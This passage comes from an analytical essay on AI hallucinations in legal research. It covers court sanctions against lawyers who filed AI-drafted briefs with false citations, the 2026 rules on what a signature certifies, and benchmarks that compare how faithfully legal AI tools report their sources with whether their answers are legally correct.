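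The brief also misdescribed both decisions. It told the court that *Washington* had reversed an enhancement like Farris's, when the court had upheld it. *Anthony* did vacate an enhancement, but only because of how the trial court had counted the people involved, an issue unrelated to Farris's appeal. The brief quoted the *Anthony* court as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed or supervised anyone, but the defendant had conceded that he did both.

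On February 23, 2026, the court ordered Howe to supply a copy of every authority he had cited and to explain who wrote the briefs and how he had checked them. He replied that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and that he then worked on the draft for six hours. He said he used the same process for the reply brief, which repeated two of the false quotations. He also said he had not used the product for an appeal before, and he accepted full responsibility.

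The judges appreciated the lawyer's frankness but called the failures "inexcusable". They removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal, and sent the opinion to the Kentucky bar's disciplinary clerk and to their chief judge to consider discipline. Under the duty to check the law, the lawyer was at fault, but Farris, who had done nothing wrong in the appeal, was harmed too. A new lawyer had to start again with new briefs, so Farris had to wait longer for an answer about his sentence.

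The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse Howe, because the quotations were false and the arguments misleading. It also wrote, citing the study by Magesh and colleagues, that lawyers must understand how a tool can go wrong even when a trusted legal publisher sells it. This largely removes the allowance that Formal Opinion 512 makes for specialised products, at least where a brief describes case law.

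Howe could have found every error by reading the authorities named in his brief. He would have seen in *Washington* that the court upheld the enhancement. *Farris* therefore strongly supports a duty to read what one cites, but it doesn't settle what happens when a lawyer reads the cited opinion carefully and the opinion is wrong.

### Real cases and false accounts of them

Other appeals courts have taken the same view, usually in cases with more fabricated material. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California court fined a lawyer $10,000 over 21 fabricated citations and quotations. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, decided three weeks before *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations in two Tennessee lawyers' briefs. The court ordered them to pay their opponents' legal fees, double costs and $15,000 each, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog. The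 lawyers had barely answered the court's questions about how they wrote the briefs. The court held that asking who wrote them, whether AI was involved and how the lawyers had checked the citations did not intrude on confidential communications with the client.

New York's first appellate decision on the subject came in a foreclosure case in January 2026. In *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier*, Fisher (2026) counted at least 23 fabricated cases across five filings, more than half of them submitted after the other side had raised the problem. The lawyer estimated that 90% of his citations were accurate, which the court called unacceptable. He had also cited a real decision as holding that a foreclosure is void if a trust was not properly formed, but that decision had held the opposite. The court fined him $5,000 for the false authorities and fined him and his client $2,500 each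 for a frivolous appeal.

Fisher added that a fake citation can bring sanctions even if the legal principle it is cited for is accurate. A lawyer can therefore get the law right and still breach the duty. The opposite case, where the citation is right but the law is wrong, is harder for this view.

Real cases with false descriptions are a large part of the problem. In *Commit or Abstain*, Demir (2026) counts 2,203 matters in Damien Charlotin's database in October 2026, of which 933, or about 42%, involved a real authority that did not support the proposition. Demir also mentions *Mercante v. Tarzia*, an October 2026 order from a federal court in New York. The person who wrote the filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. As in *Farris*, the tool came from a company that also publishes the cases.

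A small edit can make such an error less visible. A Delaware lawyer's brief in a dispute over legal fees contained fictitious citations and invented quotations. The defendants pointed them out on January 27, 2026, and he filed a corrected version the next day. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that he had deleted the quotation marks but kept the false account of the law. The new version still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the idea that company fiduciaries almost always have a financial stake aligned with the company's. *Perconti* is about the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and contains no such principle.

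The lawyer protested that the cases were real and supported his arguments, and that his opponents should have spoken to him before telling the court. Will answered that there is "nothing to negotiate" about false citations. She called the duties of candor and reasonable inquiry "nondelegable", so a lawyer can't meet them by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". She ordered the lawyer and his firm to explain why she should not sanction them.

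Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer had to pay $2,500 himself, while the firm paid nothing because it had a written AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and knew more about the risks than most of his colleagues, but he had not read the cases.

Failing to correct a mistake honestly can be more serious than the mistake itself. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who filed false quotations and misstated holdings, then told the court he had filed a draft by accident and did not mention AI. The Justice Department's internal watchdog found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candor.

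English judges have reached a similar position. In June 2025 the High Court decided *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* together. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five non-existent authorities in a housing claim. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or relied on someone else's. It referred the lawyers to their regulators but did not begin contempt proceedings.

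The *Ayinde* standard assumes that the authoritative source is right. In the invented example, a lawyer who checked the tool's answer against opinion B would have done what the English court asked, because a published judgment is about as authoritative as a source can be.

### More than one signature

Sometimes several lawyers are responsible for a filing, rather than one identifiable person. In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found in February 2026 that all five of Lexos's lawyers had violated Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authority, though it released one of them from further sanctions.

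Out-of-state lawyers in federal cases often need a local colleague to sign with them, and sometimes neither checks the cases cited. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026), a senior New York lawyer had not read the cases in a memorandum that a new lawyer in her office prepared with AI. She asked her local co-counsel to sign and file it, and he didn't read them either. The court found both in breach. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules but sanctioned only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still accepted responsibility.

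These courts hold everyone who signed responsible, so someone is accountable after an error. The rule may do less to ensure that anyone reads the cases before filing, because each signer can assume another has done it. The two firms behind the *Lacey* brief made much the same mistake in California.

In practice, opposing lawyers do a lot of the checking. They found the errors in the *LeTennier* and Delaware fee cases and in the CorMedix opinion. Courts sometimes make the offending side pay for this work. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, describes a court that ordered a plaintiff's lawyers and their firms to cover the hours the defendant spent identifying fabricated citations. In another case, a defendant tried to withdraw its motion after the plaintiff's lawyer pointed out defective citations, but the court still awarded fees. However, opponents look for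 mistakes that hurt their own client, so if both sides accept opinion B's account of case A, neither has a reason to read case A.

It is unclear whether sanctions have made lawyers more careful. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that Charlotin has seen the number of cases with hallucinated citations fall worldwide this year, which he attributes to awareness and better models. Yet Demir counts 1,264 matters from 2026 in his database, more than from all earlier years combined. Both could be right if the monthly number peaked early in the year. Both figures also include self-represented litigants, who account for most of the American cases and for whom the signing-lawyer view is least useful.

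### The rules that courts wrote in 2026

Several courts have stated what a signature on a filing means for the citations in it. Florida was the first of three large states to do so. Its local courts had issued differing orders about AI, some of which required filers to disclose that they had used it. The Supreme Court of Florida (2026), in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, replaced these orders with one statewide rule and told local courts to stop requiring AI disclosures or certifications. The rule applies to every filing, whether or not the filer used AI, and to people without lawyers.

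The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) proposes a longer text that also covers every signer. The State Bar of California proposes amending its rule on candor, so its change would apply only to lawyers.

| Rule | What the signer must represent or do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, Rule 2.515(d)(2) | The legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | In force since June 15, 2026 |
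| Texas, Rule 13(c)(1) | The signer reviewed the filing and verified its accuracy, including that citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated" | Preliminary approval on June 26, 2026, with October 1 as the expected start |
| California, candor rule | Lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate (Demir's summary) | Comment period closed on August 6, 2026; not adopted as of October |
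| Tenth Circuit | Filers must certify that a human verified all cited authorities and quotations | Posted in November 2026; enforcement from the start of 2027 |

The Texas court said it could change the text after public comments, and Demir was still calling it a proposal in October. Penalties vary, and Henderson reports that in the Tenth Circuit a party whose filing breaks the rule may lose the affected argument or the whole appeal. Connecticut's judges have taken a narrower approach, which Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* describes as a duty to independently verify the citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produced. That duty would not cover a false statement a lawyer there found by ordinary reading, which would fall under the older rules.

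### Testing the rules on opinion B

Suppose the tenant's lawyer gets the tool's answer, opens opinion B, and finds the sentence about case A exactly as the tool quoted it. The lawyer copies the sentence into a brief, cites B correctly, and never opens case A.

The lawyer probably complies with Florida's rule, because opinion B exists and the brief cites and quotes it accurately. But suppose the brief cites case A directly and mentions B only as the source of the description. Case A is now one of the "legal authorities identified", and the brief reports its outcome backwards, which is hard to call accurate citation. It would be odd for the result to depend on how the lawyer arranged the citation, since the judge receives the same false information either way.

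The Texas rule more plausibly covers this lawyer, who would represent that they had "verified" the filing's accuracy. The filing misstates what a court did, and the lawyer trusted another judge's account without checking it. But the rule's examples all involve fabrication, and nobody fabricated anything here, since the error arose when the judge in opinion B wrote the wrong word.

The Supreme Court of Texas added a comment that the rule is not meant for disputes about the interpretation, application or persuasive force of existing authorities. The comment protects lawyers who read the ginger beer case differently, but it doesn't obviously protect one who reports that a court denied a motion it granted, because that isn't a matter of interpretation. A Texas judge who applied the rule would still have to presume good faith and choose a proportionate sanction, so an honest lawyer would probably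 receive a light one.

Neither state limits its new duty to what the signer knew. In both texts, the words "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief" apply to a separate promise that the filing has some basis, not to the promise about authorities. If the texts are read literally, an honest mistake is still a breach, and good faith matters only when the judge decides what to do about the breach.

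California's proposal could be the strictest of these or among the mildest, depending on what "accurate" describes. It seems much more likely to describe the lawyer's citation, in which case citing opinion B would be allowed. If it describes the authority itself, citing B would break the rule, and lawyers would have to vouch for the correctness of every opinion they cite. In the Tenth Circuit, a person who opened B and compared the quotation with its text has verified both the authority and the quotation.

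Rule 11 requires more than any of these texts, because it applies to the tenant's legal contention as well as to the sentence that supports it. Case A is a binding decision that tenants have no such claim, so existing law does not support the brief. The lawyer could have argued that the court of appeals should change that rule, but did not know it existed. Compliance then depends on whether the lawyer's inquiry was reasonable. The brief relied on case A, by name, for the point that decides the motion, and the lawyer did not read the case. That seems hard to defend, even though a judge had already described the case.

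Quoting accurately does not always protect a lawyer. In *Precision Specialty Metals v. United States* (2003), a government lawyer who had missed a deadline to file "forthwith" quoted earlier authorities on what the word means. She left out the parts that hurt her position, including a Supreme Court passage explaining that in court practice the word usually means within 24 hours. The Federal Circuit upheld a formal reprimand under Rule 11. Unlike the tenant's lawyer, she had the missing words in front of her.

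The tenant's lawyer would not breach the duty of candor at first, because the duty forbids knowingly false statements and the lawyer believed this one. Nor does a lawyer have to disclose an adverse decision without knowing that it is adverse. Once the landlord's lawyer sends over a copy of case A, the tenant's lawyer has to correct the brief, and deleting the quotation marks would not be enough.

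A binding decision that misreads a statute causes less trouble under Rule 11, because it is existing law. One lawyer may rely on it without claiming that it was right, and the other may argue that the court should abandon it, as long as the argument isn't frivolous.

### How far behind an opinion must a lawyer look?

A lawyer can't check every case behind a citation, because an opinion may describe 20 earlier cases, and each of those may describe 20 more. Judges therefore look at the circumstances when they assess whether an inquiry was reasonable. New York's rule on frivolous conduct, which Fisher applied, directs courts to consider how much time the lawyer had to investigate and whether the lawyer carried on after the problem was apparent or someone had pointed it out.

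A workable rule is that lawyers must read each decision their brief makes a claim about, but can stop there. A lawyer who tells a court what case A held must read A itself, even if the description came from opinion B. This would add at most one decision for each borrowed description, and it would have caught both the error in opinion B and the false account of *Dang* in the CorMedix opinion. Legal writing teachers have always told students something close to this about second-hand citations.

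The signing lawyer's check would miss some errors, such as the United States Code's mistaken note about the small-town insurance provision. Few judges would call a lawyer unreasonable for trusting that note.

Malpractice law offers some guidance on good-faith reliance, because clients have sued lawyers whose advice rested on an authority that was later overturned. Three California cases concern retirement pay in divorces during a period when the law was changing. In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), a wife's lawyer had assumed that her husband's retirement benefits belonged to him alone. He had done almost no research, and could have learned from the standard reference works of the time that the assumption was doubtful. The California Supreme Court upheld a $100,000 verdict for the wife. It accepted that a lawyer can be wrong on an unsettled point without being liable, but only if he has done enough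 research to make an informed judgment.

The lawyer in *Aloy v. Mash* (1985) had a better excuse for not claiming a share of the husband's military pension for the wife in a 1971 divorce. He said he had relied on *French v. French*, a 1941 California Supreme Court decision that the court did not overrule until 1976. The same court still refused to throw out the wife's malpractice claim without a trial, because it was open to question whether he had researched the point adequately. The lawyer in *Davis v. Damrell* (1981) had given similar advice, but he had followed the developing case law, and he won. In each of these cases, the court looked at what the lawyer had done to find out whether he could rely on a published decision, and having one on his side was not enough by itself to escape liability.

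All three lawyers had to judge where the law was going. A lawyer who relies on opinion B has the easier task of looking up what a court has already done, so a plea of good faith would probably carry less weight. There seems to be no reported decision that sanctions or excuses a lawyer for repeating a judge's false description of another case. The shareholders' lawyers who cited the CorMedix opinion against Outlook Therapeutics came close to prompting such a decision, but they agreed to withdraw the citation.

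## The view that a tool is reliable when it reports its sources faithfully

A lawyer who repeats opinion B's account of case A may have to answer for it in court. The second of the four views holds that the research tool that supplied the account still did its job, which is to find relevant sources, report what they contain, and show the user where each statement comes from. Lawyers and courts can then decide whether the sources are right.

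This view fits how legal authority works. A published opinion has legal force, or at least some weight, while a language model's output has none. If a tool quietly corrected a court's binding misreading of a statute, it would give a trial lawyer the wrong rule. Even when a tool is right to reject a source, the user can't easily tell the correction from an invention, since neither matches the cited page.

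In their 2024 tests, Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's AI tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a red flag on KeyCite. One answer, about when courts of equity may also decide legal issues, included an exception from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled. The decision appeared only in the search results below the answer. Omitting these citations makes the claims most likely to be false the hardest to check.

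Faithfulness is also much easier to measure than legal correctness. An evaluator needs only the passage and the sentence to check whether one supports the other, but may have to do the research again to check whether the sentence states the law correctly. Software can check faithfulness in thousands of answers, which lets developers compare systems and see whether a change has helped.

### How groundedness is scored

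To compute a faithfulness score, an evaluator, usually a second language model known as the judge, compares each claim in the answer with the passages the system retrieved. It labels a claim supported if the claim follows from a passage, contradicted if a passage rules it out, and absent (researchers often write "neutral") if neither is true.

The hallucination rate depends heavily on how the evaluator combines the labels given to individual claims. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, and the passages support eight, contradict one and don't mention the other. The rate is 20% if both unsupported claims count, 10% if only the contradicted one counts, and 100% if any unsupported claim makes the whole answer a hallucination.

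Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026), in *CanLegalRAGBench*, a test built on Canadian court decisions, write this score in a form that lets the evidence vary:

$$G = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{I}\left[\max_{e \in E} \text{Supp}(a, e) = 1\right]$$

Here *A* is the set of claims in the answer and *E* is the evidence. Supp(*a*, *e*) is 1 if the judge decides evidence *e* supports claim *a*. The formula gives the share of claims supported by at least one piece of evidence.

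The formula measures groundedness when *E* is the set of retrieved documents. Zhao and colleagues also use it with the claims in an expert's reference answer as *E*, and call the result accuracy. Only the reference answer can contain information that the tool failed to retrieve.

### Tests of commercial tools by lawyers

Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only practice guides by the company's lawyers and editors. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without any documents to search. They preregistered their 202 questions, filing them publicly before the test, so they could not pick questions based on which ones the tools got wrong.

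Eighty questions covered general legal research, including some from bar exam practice books. The answers to another 70 depended on a particular place or date, such as when regional courts of appeals disagree on a point. The researchers based 22 questions on a false premise and asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, in 30 more.

People with legal expertise labeled every answer by hand as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then labeled each correct answer grounded if it cited valid and relevant authority, misgrounded if its citation did not support the claim or did not apply, and ungrounded if it cited nothing for a key claim. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. A false statement of law was therefore a hallucination even if the cited page contained the same false statement.

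| Tool | Correct and grounded | Refused or ungrounded | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was lower mainly because it left questions unanswered, and its direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. A fourth person relabeled 48 of the answers without seeing the original labels, and the new labels matched the originals 85% of the time.

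Mistakes in reasoning from the retrieved text contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations but only 28% of Lexis+ AI's. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, and authority that did not apply contributed to 38%; one answer can have several causes. A faithfulness score is good at finding misread sources but can miss wrong ones, so it would probably have caught a larger share of Westlaw's errors than of Lexis+ AI's.

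The result also depends on how much of the source the judge reads. In an answer to the researchers, Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for the claim that a Missouri law made unauthorized sleeping on state land a misdemeanor. The opinion describes that law, but the court went on to strike it down. A judge that saw only the descriptive passage would label the claim supported, but it should not do so if it read the whole opinion.

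The figures of 17% to 33% describe products from spring 2024, and the researchers chose hard questions, so they do not estimate how often lawyers got wrong answers in daily use. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study predates Lexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, which the publishers released in 2025. It also notes that both companies disputed the findings and that Thomson Reuters reported a lower rate in its own testing. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times and granted it only after they released their first results.

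Newer independent tests cover other products. *VLAIR*, published in October 2025 by the benchmarking company Vals AI, tested three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and lawyers working without generative AI on 200 US legal research questions. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. Part of the gap may come from length, because the lawyers wrote shorter answers and lost marks for leaving out points that the reference answers included.

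Vals AI tested more than faithfulness. Law firms wrote the reference answers, and at least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing who had produced it. Accuracy counted for half the score and citation quality for 40%. To be valid, a citation had to point to a source that exists and "remains good law". The specialist tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80% on accuracy, but the specialist tools scored six points higher on citations.

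Reference answers can go out of date too. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The reference answer, written as of March 2025, listed three states, including Colorado, with a note that Colorado's program would end on July 1. When the company collected responses in July, ChatGPT named only the other two states, which was correct by then.

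Neither of the two big publishers appears in the results. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* reported that all the market leaders were missing. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then withheld its results. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, so the published scores come only from companies willing to release them. An earlier report in February 2025 included Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, but LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) lists tasks such as summarizing documents and building chronologies, and the only research task involved securities filings.

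Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the current Westlaw and Lexis research tools that matches the 2024 study. Two tests from 2026 don't fill this gap. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes how experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks, but Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, which also designed the benchmark. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* is independent and more recent, but it tests general models, using 262 expert-written questions about US immigration law. The best of them, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 75.44% in October 2026.

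### Scores that software computes

Academic researchers usually build their own legal RAG systems so they can see what each one retrieved. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) compared eight systems. Each combined one of two search methods (matching keywords or comparing meaning) with one of four language models, the newest being GPT-5. The 317 questions were about the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code, and experts had validated the reference answers.

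An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained at least one contradicted or absent claim. The hallucination rate ranged from 8.3%, for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, to 48.3%, for the small open model Llama 3.1 8B with meaning-based search on the GDPR.

Longer answers give a system more chances to fail. On the GDPR, GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer, and on average only 1.5% of them were bad. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one in an answer would be

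$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^{18} \approx 24\%$$

Hallucinations were observed in 20% of the system's answers, yet a developer could truthfully advertise it as 98.5% faithful.

The researchers also tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by a legal expert, and concluded that the overall pattern held. The Llama systems again tended to do worst. But GPT-5 with keyword search, the best system on the civil code, went from 8.3% there to 33.8% on the new questions, so a buyer may not learn much from one set of questions about how systems would rank on another.

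It isn't entirely clear which text the judge compared the claims with. Das and colleagues also report a "strict" rate, which counts only contradicted claims. This rate should never exceed the ordinary one, yet for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code it is 16.6%, twice the ordinary rate. Perhaps the judge used the retrieved passages for the ordinary rate and the reference answers for the strict one. Das and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they leave expert review of the hallucination labels to future work.

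Zhao and colleagues checked some of the labels. To build the 532-question benchmark, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write questions that a given Canadian decision could answer, then hired law students and a paralegal to write the reference answers. When three systems did their own searching, the judge found that the retrieved documents supported 71% to 77% of their claims. Giving them the right documents raised this only to between 75% and 80%.

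However, the judge made many mistakes. The researchers examined 25 of Gemini's claims that the judge had labeled unsupported and found that about 60% reasonably synthesized the documents in different words. In a similar sample from Gemma, a smaller Google model, about 42% were legitimate. The researchers estimate that between 8% and 29% of claims were hallucinations, which is a wide range for a score valued mainly because it can be measured. The upper figure accepts every "unsupported" label for the worst system. The lower figure is for a system with 20% of its claims labeled unsupported, assuming only 40% of those are hallucinations.

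Their accuracy scores were much lower, at 42% to 49%, but this doesn't mean most of the claims were wrong. Several decisions can often support a sound answer, and a system that relied on different ones from the law student lost marks for every claim the student had not made.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, gave seven systems 72 research tasks in Chinese law and scored the citations in the long reports they produced. Each citation gets three scores from 0 to 1, for whether the source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully, and whether it supports the point at hand. The benchmark multiplies the three, so a citation that scores 0 on any one gets 0 overall. A report's Trust score is the average across its citations.

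Trust scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.91. Alibaba's legal product Farui scored highest because it wrote very little, covering less than 40% of what the tasks required and citing almost no authority. A report with no citations gets a perfect Trust score of 1.0. Li and colleagues therefore multiply Trust by separate scores for coverage and legal support, and Farui came last on the combined score. Any faithfulness score needs to be combined with scores like these, because it measures only what the tool wrote.

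The study also provides some of the best evidence for the faithfulness view. When the researchers removed citations to sources that did not seem to exist, one system's Trust score rose from 0.74 to 0.81. It rose to 0.89 when they gave a model the full results of all three checks and asked it to revise the reports. Measuring faithfulness can therefore help improve answers as well as rank them.

The judge in this study was fairly reliable. It agreed with the lead legal expert on about 90% of 837 judgments. On whether reports described statutes faithfully, it agreed with the lead expert 88% of the time, while a second expert agreed with the lead expert only 80% of the time. But the lead expert helped write the scoring rules. Li and colleagues caution that the agreement shows consistency with those rules and does not prove that the labels are legally right.

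### Opinion B under each scheme

In the invented example, opinion B wrongly reports that the court in case A denied a motion to dismiss, so the tool answers that the tenant's claim can survive one. The table shows how that answer would fare under each scheme if the scheme covered this area of law.

| Scheme | What the evaluator compares the answer with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, groundedness | Retrieved decisions | Pass |
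| Zhao and colleagues, accuracy | Reference answer by a law student or paralegal | Fail, if the writer read case A |
| Li and colleagues, Trust | Cited source, from legal databases | Pass if the answer cites B, fail if it cites A |
| Das and colleagues | Retrieved text or expert-validated reference answer | Pass against the text, fail against a correct reference |
| Magesh and colleagues | The law, as legally trained labelers understand it | Fail |
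| Vals AI | Reference answer by a law firm, and whether the citations are good law | Fail on accuracy |

A reference answer helps only if its writer looked further than the tool did. In the Canadian benchmark, a model writes each question from a particular decision. If that decision were opinion B and the law student answered from it without opening case A, the reference answer would contain the same error and the tool would pass both tests. Zhao and colleagues state that their accuracy score does not measure independent legal correctness, and that they largely ignored the dates of decisions and the rank of the courts. (Two of them, Taranukhin and Shwartz, elsewhere propose the stricter standard of legal warrant.)

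The Chinese benchmark does check some law, giving a citation to an expired statute only half credit for existence. But a citation to a case gets full credit if the case can be found, regardless of how later courts have treated it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that common-law countries may need to take that later treatment into account. Under both their scheme and Florida's rule on court filings, the same false statement gets a different result depending on whether the answer cites A or B.

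Even under Vals AI's rubric, the tool could score about 37% with zero for accuracy. Opinion B is real, relevant and not overruled, so an evaluator might give the citation two points out of three, as valid but weaker than the one in the reference answer. The rest of the score would come from full marks for clear writing. This is one reason to report accuracy separately from a combined score.

### A convincing citation to a wrong source

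The main objection to the faithfulness view is that a faithful tool can spread a source's error and make it more convincing. An error in opinion B would otherwise reach only the few people who read it, but a research tool that relies on the opinion can repeat the error to everyone who asks the question, with a link to a real judge's words. Magesh and colleagues make this point about the outdated abortion answer that cited *Reynolds*. They thought the citation's only effect was to mislead the user about how reliable the answer was. They consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, which are easier to spot.

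Their experience also suggests a limit to automated checking. They scored answers by hand partly because many answers were wrong for reasons outside the documents they cited, such as a later case that had replaced the cited one or a change in the law. Comparing an answer with its source cannot detect these errors.

Defenders of the view can reply that visible sources make the error easier to find. Opinion B cites case A, so a user who follows the link to opinion B can then look up the decision that settles the question. A chatbot that gives the same wrong answer from memory gives the user no source to check. The lawyer who exposed the CorMedix opinion did so by reading the cases the judge had cited.

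A stricter standard of faithfulness, under which a tool must keep the attribution as part of the claim, would help further. The tool could truthfully say "According to opinion B, the court in case A denied the motion", but opinion B is only second-hand evidence for the false claim that the court denied it. A tool that always kept the attribution would warn the user that it had not looked at case A, without overriding anyone's opinion. A judge that required the attribution would reject the tool's answer in the example without knowing any law. None of these schemes seems to require attribution when one court describes another's decision.

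Visible sources still take time to check. In the Canadian study, the law students and paralegal took two to three hours to answer a batch of eight questions, or roughly 20 minutes each. Zhao and colleagues expected checking the documents their systems had retrieved to be quicker, but it took the experts more than an hour per question on average. The comparison is rough because the experts were checking the output of several systems at once. Magesh and colleagues worried in 2024 that a lawyer who verifies every proposition by hand would lose much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

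The reply therefore works best for a lawyer who can open both opinions and has an hour to read them. A tenant who has no lawyer and follows the link will find the quoted sentence in a real opinion from the right court, and could reasonably stop checking there.

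## The view that an answer must be supported by law in force

A tenant who follows the tool's link to opinion B finds the quoted sentence there, so the answer passes under the faithfulness view. It fails under the third view because it states that a claim can go ahead when the law in that region does not allow it. Taranukhin and Shwartz, computer scientists at the University of British Columbia, have set out this view in detail. They argue that evaluators should check both that a citation is genuine and that legal authority licenses each important claim in the answer, a relation they call legal warrant.

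### Claim, authority and context

Warrant is a relation between three things, written W(*c*, *a*, *k*). Here *c* is a claim in the answer, and *a* is the authority for it, or a note that there is none. The legal context, *k*, includes the jurisdiction and court, the date, the stage of the case, the kind of user, and the sources the tool could search. A claim has warrant only if five conditions all hold:

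$$W(c,a,k) = \text{Exists}(a) \wedge \text{Supports}(a,c) \wedge \text{Applies}(a,k) \wedge \text{Current}(a,k) \wedge \text{Status}(c,a,k)$$

An authority is current if it is still good law on the relevant date. It meets the status condition if it has the legal standing that the tool says it has, so a tool may cite a dissenting judge as long as it does not present the dissent as the law.

The test covers only consequential claims, meaning those whose truth or falsity might affect what a user does. "You have 30 days to appeal" is consequential, while "deadlines vary" usually isn't. In a tool for lawyers, a claim is consequential if it would need a citation in a memo or brief.

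Annotators choose one of seven labels for support. Support is direct if the source states the claim and its conditions are met, inferential if the claim follows through a definition, an exception or another legal step, and partial if the source supports only something narrower. The other labels are contradiction, no address (the source covers the topic but not the point), out of scope (the source does not apply), and unsettled (valid sources conflict or no controlling source gives an answer).

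Taranukhin and Shwartz also list eight ways an answer can fail. The examples in this table come from their work and from cases described earlier, except the procedural posture example, which is invented.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The authority or quotation does not exist | *Varghese*, in the *Mata* case |
| Attribution | A real source does not support the claim | The *Farris* brief's account of *Washington* |
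| Authority status | The answer presents weaker material as controlling law | A headnote cited as the court's holding |
| Jurisdiction | The law comes from the wrong place or court | A California trial order in a British Columbia housing dispute |
| Temporality | The rule is obsolete or not yet in force | The *Casey* abortion test after 2022 |
| Procedural posture | The answer ignores the stage of the case | A refusal to dismiss, cited as a final win for the plaintiff |
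| False-premise compliance | The answer accepts a mistake in the question | Explaining a dissent that Justice Ginsburg never wrote |
| Epistemic overreach | The answer is confident without enough law or facts | A housing deadline for a user who has not said where they live |

### A real rule with the wrong deadline

Their main example is a user who lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal the judgment, which the court entered on May 1, 2026. The AI's answer is yes, with a citation to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule does set a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil appeals, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when the United States or a federal agency is a party.

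| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the cited rule exist? | Pass |
| Is it about the right topic? | Pass |
| Does its text support the sentence in the answer? | Partial, because it gives 30 days only for ordinary cases |
| Does it apply to this user's case? | Fail |
| Does it support the advice to this user? | Fail |

A judge that saw only the first rule could easily rate the answer as faithful. Finding the mistake requires comparing the rule with the facts and looking for an exception.

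The user had until June 30. The tool's answer would put the deadline at June 1, because May 31 was a Sunday. Someone who believed it and filed early would lose nothing, but someone who asked in mid-June might abandon an appeal that was still available. The opposite mistake would be worse, because a person who lost to a private company and waited 60 days would normally be too late to appeal.

If the opponent had been a private company, the same answer with the same citation would have had warrant. Only the context would be different, which is why *k* is part of the relation.

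### Answer, narrow, ask, warn, correct or abstain

A tool could avoid every unwarranted claim by refusing to answer anything, but that would be a poor result for people without lawyers. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a 2022 finding that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems.

They therefore score the tool's response separately from the warrant for its claims. A good response may combine several of six acts: answering the question, narrowing it to the part the law supports, asking for a missing fact, warning about a likely mistake, correcting a false premise, and declining to draw a particular conclusion. When the tenant with no heating asks about a filing deadline, the tool could explain how to request repairs, ask where the tenant lives, and withhold the deadline until it knows.

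Annotators decide which acts the question called for and compare them with what the tool did. The comparison uses an F1 score, which combines the share of the tool's acts that were appropriate (precision) with the share of the appropriate acts it performed (recall):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

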